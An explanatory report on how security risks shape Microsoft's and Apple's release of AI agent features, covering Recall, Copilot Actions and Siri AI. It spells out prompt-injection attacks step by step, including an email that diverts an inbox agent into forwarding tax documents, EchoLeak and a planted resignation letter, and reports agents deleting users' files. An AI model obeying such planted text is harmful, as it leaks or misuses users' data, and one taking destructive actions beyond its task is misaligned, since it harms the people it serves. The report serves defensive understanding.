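# How security concerns shape which AI agent features large consumer firms release or withhold

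## What makes agent features risky, and how a security reason can be recognised

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions, such as sending mail, running code or buying things, as well as answering questions. Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Amazon and ByteDance have all worked on agents for ordinary consumers. Some features came out late or with parts switched off, and others disappeared after being announced. The firms have often given security as the reason. But OpenClaw, an open-source agent that anyone can download, change and run on their own machine, spread in early 2026 with few restrictions. This contrast raises the questions of how far security explains the large firms' caution and whether that caution keeps risky agents out of people's hands. The answers depend on what the risk is and what would count as evidence that a firm acted on it.

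### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

A plain chatbot takes in text and returns text. A wrong answer usually causes harm only if a person acts on it. An agent also has tools, which are functions of other software that the model can call to do things like search the mailbox, open a web page or send a message. The model receives the user's request and chooses a tool. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and this loop repeats until the task is finished.

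Apple demonstrated such a loop in June 2026, when a presenter asked its new Siri assistant to plan a party for a World Cup match. Siri looked up the schedule online, suggested dishes, found a mention of coconut cookies in the presenter's message history and drafted an invitation for a group chat. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* points out that such tasks require access to mail, photographs, messages and calendar, which Apple had spent years walling off.

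Other agents ask for similar permissions. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in 2025, reaches a user's email, calendar and stored files through links called connectors, and can work on websites where the user has logged in. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* describes two limits that OpenAI placed on it. The agent runs in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach (here a virtual machine on OpenAI's servers). It also has a confirmation step, where it must stop and ask the user before acting. The sandbox protects the user's computer but does much less to protect the mailbox, because the user has connected it to the agent.

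### A prompt injection, step by step

Prompt injection is an attack in which text the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, contains instructions that the agent then follows. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the agent in the company's web browser, sketches a case in which an email diverts the agent from summarising an inbox. Spelled out, the attack runs like this:

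1. The attacker sends the user an ordinary-looking email. One passage in it addresses the assistant, telling it to find the user's tax documents and forward them to an outside address. The user may be unable to see this passage, since senders can style text to be invisible.
2. The user, who has not opened the email, asks the agent to summarise the unread messages.
3. The agent calls its mail tool. The text of every unread message, the attacker's included, joins the user's request in the model's input.
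4. The model works out the next step. If it takes the planted passage for part of its task, it searches the mailbox for the tax documents.
5. The agent forwards them. The mail service receives a valid request from the user's own account and has no reason to refuse it.

The attack required no password and no click on a link by the user. A confirmation step before sending could have stopped it at the last stage if the user had read the request carefully.

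Researchers have shown that such attacks work on real products. In 2025 the firm Aim Security found one, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. A single email contained instructions that the assistant carried out when the recipient later asked about something unrelated. According to Scientific American, Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have used it. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to look for weaknesses in its browser agent. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, one of the attacker's emails led the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead.

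Criminals have begun to try the method too. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions for assistants that summarise inboxes. The instructions were meant to make the assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not report how widespread the campaign was, and its finding does not show how often such attacks succeed.

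### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web form, such as the one for a name. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, describes a similar problem in the old telephone network, which carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a person could whistle commands into the phone. Engineers fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s.

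Language models have no separate channel for instructions. The developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email all become one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the same layers of the network process all of it, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes on the agency's behalf in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that inside the model there is only ever the "next token". He calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges. He thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed in the way SQL injection can be.

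Developers can make prompt injection less likely to succeed by training models to prioritise the user's instructions, marking outside text as data, and running filters that look for attacks. Filtering is difficult because a good injection need not look like an attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers had used against ChatGPT. The email reads like a colleague's note about a restructuring and claims in passing that the assistant has full authorisation to retrieve employee records. To catch such an email, a filter would have to detect a lie, often without knowing the context.

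Sources disagree about how far the odds of a successful injection have fallen. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published by the AI developer Anthropic in August 2026, describes a test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against the company's newest models with an automated checker switched on. Within three weeks, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, relayed an outside researcher's report of a successful attack on the same product. OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". A firm deciding whether to release an agent feature therefore has to assume that some injections will succeed and ask how much damage they could do.

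### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a rule of thumb that three capabilities are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The inbox case has all three, because the mailbox holds the tax documents, any stranger can put text into it, and the agent can send mail. Removing the agent's ability to send mail may not be enough, because data can leave by less obvious routes. In EchoLeak, the stolen information went out through an image that the software loaded automatically.

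Removing any one of the three stops the theft even if the model follows the malicious instructions, and several product restrictions make sense for this reason. OpenAI's browser agent has a logged-out mode, which keeps it out of the user's accounts and so away from much of their private data. In June 2026 OpenAI began to offer Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that could carry data out of ChatGPT. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, welcomed it because the limits are fixed rules that a cleverly worded prompt cannot override. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings must be weaker. OpenAI's security chief said the mode reduced functionality and was for people at elevated risk. This loss of functionality is the firms' basic difficulty, since a personal assistant is useful largely because it can read private data, take in what other people send and act on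 the result.

The trifecta describes only data theft, but an injection can do other kinds of harm, as in the resignation-letter attack, where no data was stolen. OpenAI's engineers use a broader test. An attacker needs a "source", which is a way to influence the agent, and a "sink", which is a capability that does harm in the wrong circumstances. Sending mail, buying things and deleting files are all sinks.

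### Mistakes without an attacker

Agents also do damage when nobody has attacked them. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, described how Anthropic's Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. He recovered the files from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deleted 48,000 files in less than two minutes.

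Willison treats accidents and prompt injection as separate safety problems and worries more about injection. The distinction is well founded because a backup can undo a deletion, as Baude's did, but nobody can take back a document once a thief has it. Accidents also become rarer as models improve, but attackers look for whatever weaknesses remain, which is why Willison regards a defence that works 99% of the time as a failure.

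Confirmation steps are meant to catch both, but they depend on people paying attention. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one routine request with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The testers may have been more careless than usual because they were working in a test environment with none of their own files at stake, and Anthropic was making the case for its automated checker. Still, adding a confirmation step does not by itself make an agent safe.

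Accidents also make it harder to tell why a firm withholds a feature. An agent that deletes the wrong files is both unsafe and a bad product, so a firm that holds it back could truthfully give either reason.

### Recognising a security reason

Withholding, as used here, covers any decision to keep an agent feature from people who might otherwise have it. It takes four forms:

- Delay: the firm announces a feature and ships it later than promised, as Apple did with the more personal Siri.
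- Restriction: the firm ships the feature with limits, as OpenAI did by having its browser agent ask before it completes a purchase.
- Withdrawal: the firm takes back something it has released or was about to release, as Microsoft did in 2024 with Recall, a Windows feature that stored regular snapshots of the user's screen.
- Denial of access: the firm keeps other companies' agents away from its platform or data, as Apple has sought to do in the European Union by resisting rules that would open iPhones to rival assistants.

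Common forms of restriction include staged rollouts, in which a small group such as testers or paying subscribers gets the feature first. They also include opt-in features, which stay off until the user turns them on.

Evidence that security motivated a decision can be graded by how close the source is to the decision. Sometimes the firm itself gives security as the reason, as Apple did when it resisted the European rules. Such a statement at least commits the firm to a position that others can check, but it is also the explanation a firm would most like people to believe, because protecting users sounds better than admitting that a feature does not work yet. In other cases, journalists report what insiders say. Employees may be franker than a press office, but they are usually anonymous, may know only part of the story, and sometimes have a quarrel with their employer.

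The weakest grade of evidence is inference by outsiders. When Apple delayed the new Siri in March 2025, it told reporters only that the work would take "longer than we thought". Willison, in *Apple Is Delaying the 'More Personalized Siri' Apple Intelligence Features*, had "a hunch" that security was involved, because an assistant with private data, tools and exposure to strangers' messages is the worst case for prompt injection. His argument that Apple had reason to worry is sound, but it is weak evidence that security caused the delay.

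Every case also has explanations other than security to test. The feature may work badly even when nobody attacks it. It may cost too much to run for everyone, in which case the limits should vary with subscription price or computing capacity. Regulators may block it, in which case it should be available in some countries but not others. Or the firm may gain commercially from withholding or limiting the feature, most obviously when it refuses rivals the access it gives its own assistant.

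These explanations often overlap. Apple said in June 2026 that the new Siri would not come to iPhones in the European Union at launch, because EU competition law would require it to give other assistants the same deep access to user data. Regulation, security and commercial advantage each gave Apple a reason to withhold the feature. Apple maintained that its design limited risks that a competitor's might not, but at the time no independent researcher had tested the new Siri in real-world use.

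The sequence of events can sometimes indicate whether security was the reason for a restriction. In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for office tasks, only to subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month. On 14 January Willison relayed a report from the firm Prompt Armor that an injection could make Cowork hand over the user's files. By 16 January Anthropic had opened it to $20 subscribers. This timing makes cost or capacity a more likely reason for the original limit than security, although Anthropic may have fixed the flaw in between. A security motive is more believable when the firm withholds only the capability that creates the danger, or when it releases the feature after a fix that it can name.

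All of this applies only to decisions that outsiders can see. If a firm builds an agent, finds in testing that a hostile email can take it over, and drops the project, it usually leaves no public trace. Catalogues of agents do not record such projects either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), for example, covers 30 widely used products, all of them released. The public record therefore over-represents firms that announce features early and then have to retreat publicly. A company that keeps quiet until a product is ready will seem to have withheld nothing, however much it has discarded. The known cases cannot show what share of abandoned agent features firms dropped for security reasons, and firms may have had quite different reasons for the ones they dropped privately.

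## Microsoft: Recall withdrawn and rebuilt, and Windows agents switched off by default

Recall is a Windows search tool that records what its user sees on screen. It takes no actions, so it is not an agent, but it is included here because it is the clearest public example of outside security criticism reversing a large firm's release. Microsoft announced Recall, defended it and pulled it from a launch within four weeks in 2024. The record it keeps could also supply the private data in Willison's lethal trifecta.

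### The first design and Kevin Beaumont's test

Microsoft introduced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a selling point of its new Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI models on the device. Recall would take a picture of the screen, called a snapshot, every few seconds. Software on the PC would extract the text so that the user could later search for a half-remembered web page, chat or document. According to Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), the snapshots stay on the device and the company does not receive them.

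Storing Recall's data locally protects it from a breach at Microsoft but not from malicious software on the user's own PC. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, obtained Recall before its release and found that it was on by default. It saved screenshots in the user's own folder and the text extracted from them in an SQLite database, which is a single file. Any program running under the user's account could open that file. Tsai, in *Privacy of Windows Copilot+ Recall*, quotes Beaumont as saying that a thief would not need administrator rights.

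Microsoft had told journalists that a hacker could not take Recall data remotely. Beaumont replied that he had already automated the theft. Criminals have long used infostealers, programs that collect passwords from an infected PC and send them out, and Beaumont thought criminals could easily adapt them to take Recall's file as well. He ran an off-the-shelf infostealer on a PC protected by Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's security product for businesses. *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* (Willison, 2024) quotes his finding that Defender detected the program but took more than ten minutes to act, and by then the data was gone.

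Microsoft encrypted the snapshots only by encrypting the disk they were stored on. According to Beaumont, quoted by the news site Security Affairs, this protects the files from someone who steals the laptop but not from malware running under the owner's account, because once the owner has logged in, Windows decrypts files for any software that account runs.

The file was also unusually valuable to a thief. Microsoft warned in its own FAQ, which Beaumont quoted, that Recall would "not hide information such as passwords or financial account numbers". Users could exclude websites, but he found that this worked only in Microsoft's Edge browser. Recall also recorded private browsing in Firefox and in the Tor browser. He estimated that a single theft could yield everything a person had typed and viewed in the last three months.

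iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that a second researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published TotalRecall, a tool that extracted information from Recall's unencrypted database. Because the tool was public and worked, Microsoft could hardly claim that the danger was theoretical.

### The withdrawal in June 2024

On 7 June, Microsoft announced that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on while setting up the PC. Users would have to enrol in Windows Hello, which signs them in by face or fingerprint, and confirm that they were present before searching. Recall would decrypt snapshots only after that check, and Microsoft had also encrypted the search database. Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows and devices, wrote that the company had "heard a clear signal" (Redmond Channel Partner, *Microsoft Reconsiders Controversial Windows Recall Feature*,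 2024). Microsoft still planned to ship Recall with the new PCs on 18 June.

On 13 June, five days before the launch, Microsoft removed Recall from it. The feature would go first to the Windows Insider Program, whose members test unfinished versions of Windows. Microsoft said it wanted Recall to meet its "high standards for quality and security" and repeated that security was its top priority.

Microsoft stated a security motive, and most of the alternatives fit badly. Recall ran on the customer's own chip, so withdrawing it did not save Microsoft money on servers. The withdrawal covered all Copilot+ PCs, whereas a regulatory obstacle would probably have affected only some countries. Microsoft also had no obvious commercial gain, since it was giving up an exclusive feature of machines about to go on sale. Poor quality is harder to rule out, because Microsoft mentioned quality alongside security.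 But the changes it had announced six days earlier addressed critics' objections about data protection and consent.

The timing suggests that publicity prompted Microsoft to change Recall. Microsoft knew how it had built the database before any outsider looked at it. It had declared security its top priority in a post on 3 May, yet it announced Recall in its original form on 20 May. Between then and 13 June, outsiders demonstrated the weakness and the press covered it. Willison, in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, welcomed the changes of 7 June as a response to "widespread criticism". Microsoft may well have been sincere about security, but it acted when the flaw also threatened its reputation, and it might have shipped a similar flaw in a less prominent feature.

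Microsoft took ten months to bring Recall back. It planned an Insider-only test release for October 2024, according to ITPro's *Windows Recall is launching in October*. A timeline by Vivian Voss shows that Microsoft missed that date, gave Insiders a redesigned version in November, and released it generally on Copilot+ PCs in April 2025. The missed date is consistent with a redesign that was harder than expected, but also with an ordinary engineering delay.

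### The old and new designs compared

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (September 2024) describes the new version in detail. The new version changes every part that Beaumont criticised in the one he tested.

| Part | Design announced in May 2024 | Rebuilt design |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Disk encryption only, so any program in the user's session could read the text | A separate key for each snapshot, and encryption of the search index |
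| Windows Hello | No further check after logging in to the PC | Required to turn Recall on, to search it and to change its settings |
| Isolation | Ordinary files in the user's folder | Decryption and searching take place in a protected area of memory |
| Sensitive content | No filtering of passwords or account numbers | A filter, on by default, that reduces storage of passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers |
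| Default setting | On | Off unless the user turns it on, and users can remove it from Windows |

A layer of software beneath Windows isolates the protected area of memory, called an enclave, so that even an administrator or the core of Windows cannot read it. A security chip in the PC guards the encryption keys, which are tied to the user's Windows Hello identity. When someone searches, Windows Hello first confirms the user's identity. The enclave then decrypts what it needs, runs the search and passes only the results to the Recall window. The authorisation expires after a time, and limits on the rate of requests make it harder for malware to extract the whole archive. An infostealer that only copied the files, as Beaumont's did, would now get encrypted data and no key.

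Microsoft said that an internal team had spent months trying to break into the new design and that an outside security company had tested it independently. It did not name the company or publish the findings in that post.

Microsoft makes a weaker claim for the content filter than for the encryption, saying only that the filter "helps reduce" the storage of sensitive details. Recall had at one stage captured credit card and social security numbers, according to ITPro's *Third time lucky?*, an article on the 2025 release. The opt-in setting lets a PC's owner choose whether to use Recall, but people who message that owner have no say in whether Recall stores what they write. *Signal Blocks Windows Recall* (Schneier, 2025) notes that Signal, the encrypted messaging app, blocked Recall in May 2025. The redesign had evidently not satisfied Signal's developer, whose users depend on private conversation.

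### What researchers could still extract

In March 2026 Hagenah told Microsoft that he could get data out of the rebuilt Recall. The weakness was in the program that displays the results. It receives decrypted snapshots and runs outside the enclave, where other software under the same account can interfere with it. Hagenah had not broken the encryption, and he called the enclave itself "rock solid". His new tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, collects the decrypted data after the user has signed in with Windows Hello, and it needs no administrator rights.

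Windows Central reports that even without a Windows Hello check, the tool could take the most recent snapshots and certain information about the database, and could delete the entire archive.

On 3 April Microsoft closed the case and ruled that this was not a vulnerability. David Weston, a vice president for security, said the access did not "represent a bypass of a security boundary", in a statement quoted in Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 Recall tool exposes data risks*. The 2024 design post partly supports him, because in it Microsoft classed the Recall window as untrusted and accepted that the system must release whatever the user asks to see. But Microsoft also wrote there that the time limit on authorisation restricts malware trying to "ride along" with a user's sign-in, and riding along is close to what Hagenah's tool does.

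Microsoft's ruling is defensible as a classification, because software running as the user can do much of what the user can do. But it is less reassuring to someone deciding whether to turn Recall on, because malware in a logged-in session, the attacker in Beaumont's original test, can still obtain the archive. Theft is now harder because malware can extract most of the data only after the user signs in with Windows Hello, and a PC whose owner never enabled Recall has no archive to steal. These changes improve security but provide less protection than Microsoft's description led people to expect.

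### Recall in 2026 and the cost of the first launch

Microsoft has kept Recall but is moving away from Copilot+, the brand it created to sell the feature. *Microsoft backs away from Copilot PC branding as OEMs abandon the label* (Bowden, 2026) reports that the company confirmed in September 2026 that its new Surface computers would drop the Copilot+ name but keep all the Copilot+ features. Other PC makers were dropping the label too. Slashdot's *Is Microsoft Quietly Killing Off Its 'Copilot+ PC' Brand?* (2026) quotes Windows Central's view that the discovery of Recall's poor security had "pretty much tarnished" the brand. This is a journalist's explanation, and the label may have failed for other reasons, but it suggests that withdrawing and repairing Recall did not undo the damage from announcing it in an unsafe state.

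Microsoft has also begun testing Context Vault, which offers an AI search similar to Recall's but takes no automatic screenshots, so it covers only what users add by hand. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* reported in October 2026 that people would have to install it from the Microsoft Store, and that the first reactions were still largely negative. Despite Recall's reception, OpenAI released a similar feature for Mac users in August 2026, called Computer History, which lets ChatGPT remember what they do on their computers. Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac* compared it directly with Recall.

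### Windows agents, off from the start

When Microsoft introduced agents that act on a PC, it published the restrictions along with the feature. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), posted on 16 October, introduced an experimental version of Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls through a person's apps to do tasks such as organising files, booking tickets or sending emails. A version released earlier that year worked on websites. The new one could reach files on the computer, and Microsoft offered it only to Windows Insiders, beginning a gradual rollout on 17 November.

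The agent runs under its own Windows account, so Windows can give it different permissions from the user's and record which of them took each action. It works in what Microsoft calls an agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop, where it sees little of what the user is doing. The workspace is lighter than a full virtual machine and lets the user and the agent work at the same time. Users can watch the agent and take over, and it may ask for approval before a sensitive step. Microsoft also requires agents that integrate with Windows to carry a digital signature from a trusted source, so that Microsoft can block any agent that turns out to be malicious.

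Windows agent features are off by default, and only an administrator can turn them on, according to Microsoft's support page *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025). Once on, the setting applies to everyone who uses the PC, so a family member can end up with features they never chose.

The same page warns that prompt injection, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection, can lead to "data exfiltration or malware installation". Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* quotes advice to enable the feature only "if you understand the security implications". Few consumer products carry such a frank warning, but it leaves the decision to users, many of whom will not be able to judge the risk.

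The workspace limits how far an attack can spread, but it does not remove the lethal trifecta. At first, turning on the setting let agents read and change files in the six folders where most people keep their private files: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. A downloaded document can contain an attacker's text, and an agent that sends email can pass data out. In December 2025 Microsoft made Windows ask before an agent opened the folders and gave each agent its own setting. The choice remained coarse, because selecting "allow always" opens all six.

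Microsoft has promised to treat the workspace as a security boundary, which means that it will fix flaws that let an agent escape. This is a stronger commitment than it made for the window that displays Recall's results. But an agent could follow a planted instruction and email a file from a folder it already has permission to read without escaping the workspace. Microsoft could consider such a theft to be within the design, by the reasoning it applied to Hagenah's report.

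It is less clear than with Recall how much of Microsoft's caution was about security. Microsoft said it would add finer security and privacy controls before a broad release, and it named the attack it was worried about. But it also listed ordinary faults, such as misleading warnings at shutdown and PCs that would not go to sleep during an active Copilot conversation. A company would probably limit software in that state to testers even if nobody could attack it. Security better explains the separate account, the workspace and the decision to leave the setting off by default even for people who had volunteered to test unfinished software.

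In June 2026 Microsoft's support page still described Copilot Actions as a preview for Insiders. On 7 October the company wrote that Copilot "will be able to" use information from the PC and take action there with the user's permission. The future tense suggests Microsoft had not yet released the full feature to everyone, a year after introducing it.

### Controls for everyone's agents

During 2026 Microsoft put much of its effort into containing agents, including other companies' agents. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), published on 2 June, announced a preview of Microsoft Execution Containers. These let a developer or a company's IT department list the files and network addresses an agent may use, and Windows blocks everything else while the agent runs. The mildest form confines a single process, such as code the model has just written. A stronger form gives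 the agent a separate session and account, much like the agent workspace. Microsoft also planned small virtual machines for riskier work, citing language models' growing ability to escape from sandboxes.

The containers became generally available on 7 October. "An agent cannot be its own security authority," Microsoft wrote in the announcement. It gave the example of a programming agent asked to update a website. The agent may need to read the live server's configuration, and may try to change it as the quickest way to finish. If the policy allows only reading, Windows blocks the change. Like the fixed limits in OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, this rule doesn't depend on the model's decisions, so it would hold even if an attacker's text had suggested the change. The protection is only as good as the policy, though, and a personal assistant with broad permissions would still have a lot of access that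 could be misused.

A second set of controls detects agents that are already running. In May 2026 Microsoft launched Agent 365, a service for tracking organisations' agents, and said it would detect agents on Windows PCs, starting with OpenClaw. By November administrators could find 60 types of local agent, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Microsoft's own GitHub Copilot, and restrict any they had not approved, according to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026). Microsoft (2026) says organisations registered more than 50 million agents with the service in its first six months. Adoption on that scale gives Microsoft a commercial reason to offer these controls as well as a security one.

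Home users get less protection than office workers because no IT department manages their PCs, so whether an agent runs in a container depends largely on its developer. Microsoft says that Defender, the antivirus program included with Windows, now protects consumers against prompt injection in real time, but the June announcement gives no figures for how many attacks Defender stops.

Microsoft also chose to work with OpenClaw, an agent from outside the company. By June 2026 OpenClaw could run inside Execution Containers, and people could install it through a new Windows companion app. The policy makes sense for the owner of an operating system, since people were going to run OpenClaw anyway and a container reduces the damage it can do. But it also meant that while Microsoft still limited its own desktop agent, Copilot Actions, to a preview for testers, an outside agent with similar powers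 was becoming easier to set up on the same PCs.

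## Apple: the delayed Siri and the agent it has not released

Microsoft gave its Windows agent to testers with a frank warning. Apple announced in June 2024 that Siri would be able to act inside people's apps, but did not release that version until September 2026. It still has not released an agent that can complete a long task on its own. Some outsiders attributed the delay to security, but Apple did not, and there is better evidence for a simpler explanation.

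### The promise of 2024 and the delay of 2025

On 10 June 2024 Apple (2024) announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac. Apple wrote that the software would "take action across apps" and draw on the user's "personal context". The plans included a much more capable Siri. 9to5Mac's *Smarter Siri delay could be caused by major security concerns, suggests developer* lists three abilities that Apple promised, and another article from 9to5Mac gives examples of what people would be able to say:

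- Personal context: Siri would use the personal information on the device to answer requests.
- Screen awareness: a user looking at an address could say "Add this address to her contact card", and Siri would work out what the user meant.
- Actions inside apps: a user could say "Make this photo pop, and add it to my Miami 2025 note", and Siri would edit the picture and file it.

Acting inside apps would make Siri an agent, with all the parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

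Apple had promoted these features in celebrity advertisements for its flagship iPhones, according to *Apple Confirms Delayed Launch of Personalized Siri Features*, a Pixel Envy blog post from the day Apple confirmed the delay. The post also quotes a February 2025 Bloomberg report by Mark Gurman, whose unnamed sources said that Apple was still racing to finish the software and that some features planned for April might slip to May "or later".

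On 7 March 2025, Apple told a few journalists that the personalised version of Siri would be delayed. TidBITS's *Apple Delays "More Personalized" Siri* (2025) reproduces the statement by Jacqueline Roy, an Apple spokeswoman. Roy listed improvements to Siri from the previous six months, such as typed requests and a link to ChatGPT, then said of the personalised version, "It's going to take us longer than we thought to deliver on these features". Apple expected to roll them out "in the coming year", which could have meant late 2025 or some time in 2026. Roy did not explain the delay. Apple quietly deleted an iPhone 16 advertisement for the features but kept promoting them on its website, with new disclaimers.

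### Did prompt injection cause the delay?

Willison suspected that Apple had run into prompt injection. He had published a warning about personal assistants in November 2023, and he wrote after Apple's announcement that the problem looked no closer to being solved than it had then.

John Gruber, who has written about Apple for more than two decades, took the idea further the next day in Daring Fireball's *Simon Willison on the Privacy/Security Risks of Personalized Siri, vis-à-vis Prompt Injection* (2025). He wrote that developers defending against prompt injection "can tighten the lid, but they can't completely seal it", and he thought private information needed an airtight seal. On a pessimistic reading, Apple had to get the new Siri right, but the way language models work might make that impossible.

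Neither writer cited anyone at Apple, and the theory remains an inference from the product's design. 9to5Mac found it plausible because Apple markets its products as private, and heise's *Better AI Siri* described it as circulating among developers. Both articles took the theory from Willison, so they add no independent evidence.

The evidence that the features did not work well enough comes from closer to the decision. Before the delay, Bloomberg reported that many Apple employees testing the new Siri found it inconsistent. 9to5Mac summarises a technical explanation. Apple had layered two versions of Siri, with the old one handling the tasks Siri had always done and the new one intercepting more complex commands, and was reportedly struggling to combine them.

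A week after the delay, Gurman reported leaked details of internal meetings at Apple. Willison (2025), *Apple's Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*, links to the story and highlights its explanation of the delay. Walker, the Siri chief, told staff that Apple had delayed the features because of "quality issues". The technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Walker said Apple wanted to polish the features before releasing them, even though competitors might have launched them as they were.

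Walker's account is the best evidence available about the delay. He ran the product and was talking to employees who knew how well it worked. The remark about Apple's high standards was flattering to the company, but the failure rate was embarrassing, and Apple had little reason to make it up. The account was leaked, so outsiders have only the parts that Gurman's sources passed on.

A failure rate of 20% to 33% alone would also have been enough to justify a delay. If the figures applied to individual requests, someone who made five requests a day would have seen an average of at least one failure a day. Some failures might have been dangerous as well as annoying, since an assistant that misunderstands a request could send a message to the wrong person. But this is a reliability problem, which Apple would have had to fix even if there were no attackers.

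The other possible motives, regulation and commercial gain, explain the delay poorly. If a regulator had been the obstacle, Apple probably would have limited the delay to particular countries, but it did not. It also had no obvious commercial reason to withhold something it was already advertising.

Apple's next step also supports the quality explanation. It replaced the layered system with a Siri it described as "rebuilt from the ground up", using new models. Scientific American cites a Bloomberg report that Apple based the largest of these on a version of Google's Gemini, which it licensed for about $1 billion a year. If prompt injection had been Apple's only problem, a stronger model would have helped little, because Google had not solved prompt injection either.

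Gruber's pessimistic version of the security theory has not held up, because Apple released the new Siri in 2026 while its own engineers were still telling developers that nobody had solved the problem. Apple may still have needed part of the extra time to build safeguards. But its published account of those safeguards does not connect them with the delay, so there is no direct evidence that security contributed to the decision.

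### What Siri AI does

Apple introduced the new version, called Siri AI, on 8 June 2026 (Apple, 2026). Developers could test it that day, and public testers followed over the summer. According to Apple's news page, the general release came on 14 September, though Apple had said in June that it would carry a beta label. 9to5Mac reported that it would start in English and gain five more languages in October. It needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later, or a comparably recent Mac or iPad. At launch, Apple did not offer it on iPhones or iPads in the European Union, or on any device in China.

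MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* judges that Apple had now delivered what it promised in 2024. Siri AI can find a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message, or a hotel confirmation number in an old email. It can answer questions about what is on the screen. Apple also named several things that it can do as well as find:

- draft an email from scratch, in the style the user normally uses with that recipient
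- edit a set of photos and share them
- add a recipe to the Notes app during a conversation about what to bring to a dinner
- split a bill with friends through Apple Cash, the company's payment service, in the United States

These actions make Siri AI an agent in the sense used here, but a narrow one. Microsoft's Copilot Actions clicks and types in an app as a person would, whereas Siri AI can only choose from actions that Apple and other developers have described to it in advance. A photo app, for example, can declare a "delete photo" action, which then joins what Apple calls Siri's toolbox.

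This approach makes Siri AI less flexible and relies on outside developers. Pixel Envy pointed out in 2025 that Siri's usefulness would depend on how many of them took part, and that Apple could no longer take their support for granted. The security benefit is that Apple can assess the risk of a declared action before anyone uses it, which is much harder to do with an agent that can press any button on the screen.

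### When Siri asks for confirmation

Apple explained how it assesses that risk in *Secure your app*, a talk for developers at its 2026 conference. When Siri's model picks an action, the system checks it before running it. The check combines a fixed risk label, based on what the action can do, with the current state of the system, including whether the model has been reading material that an outsider could have written. Actions that delete data, send data out or change something other people share are labelled as riskier. If the combined risk is high, Siri asks the user to confirm and runs the action only if they do.

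The engineers used a kitchen timer to show why a fixed label is not enough. Setting a timer without confirmation can be risky, even though it seems harmless, because the model chooses the timer's name. An attacker's email could lead the model to create a timer whose name contains further instructions. When the user later asks which timers are running, Siri reads the name and takes in the attacker's text again, in a conversation unrelated to the email. The system therefore needs to judge from the circumstances whether to ask for confirmation.

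Siri also works on a locked phone, so a thief could speak to it. Apple requires the owner to unlock the device before Siri runs certain sensitive actions. Outside developers can make this requirement stricter for their own apps, but the programming tools will not build an app that weakens it below Apple's minimum.

Confirmations could be more useful if Siri asks for them only when the risk seems high. Anthropic found that people approve nearly all permission requests, which suggests that approving frequent prompts becomes a habit. Users may read a rare prompt more carefully. But they then depend on Apple's risk check to identify when confirmation is needed. Apple keeps the risk labels internal, so neither users nor outside researchers can look up exactly when Siri will ask.

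Siri reportedly asks for permission again if a conversation moves on to personal data it has not yet used. This detail comes from *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection*, in which Crosley, a developer who transcribed a question session with Apple's privacy and security staff, paraphrases the session. Crosley also reports that only one program, which runs in a sandbox, can collect the user's data and prepare it for Apple's servers. Apple publishes no transcript of such sessions, so these details are less certain than those from the recorded talk.

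### What Apple has published about prompt injection

The talk is unusually open for Apple, which says little about its unreleased products. The engineers cited Willison's lethal trifecta and widened its third part from sending data out to any action with a side effect, including payments and deletions. Their version is close to OpenAI's test of sources and sinks.

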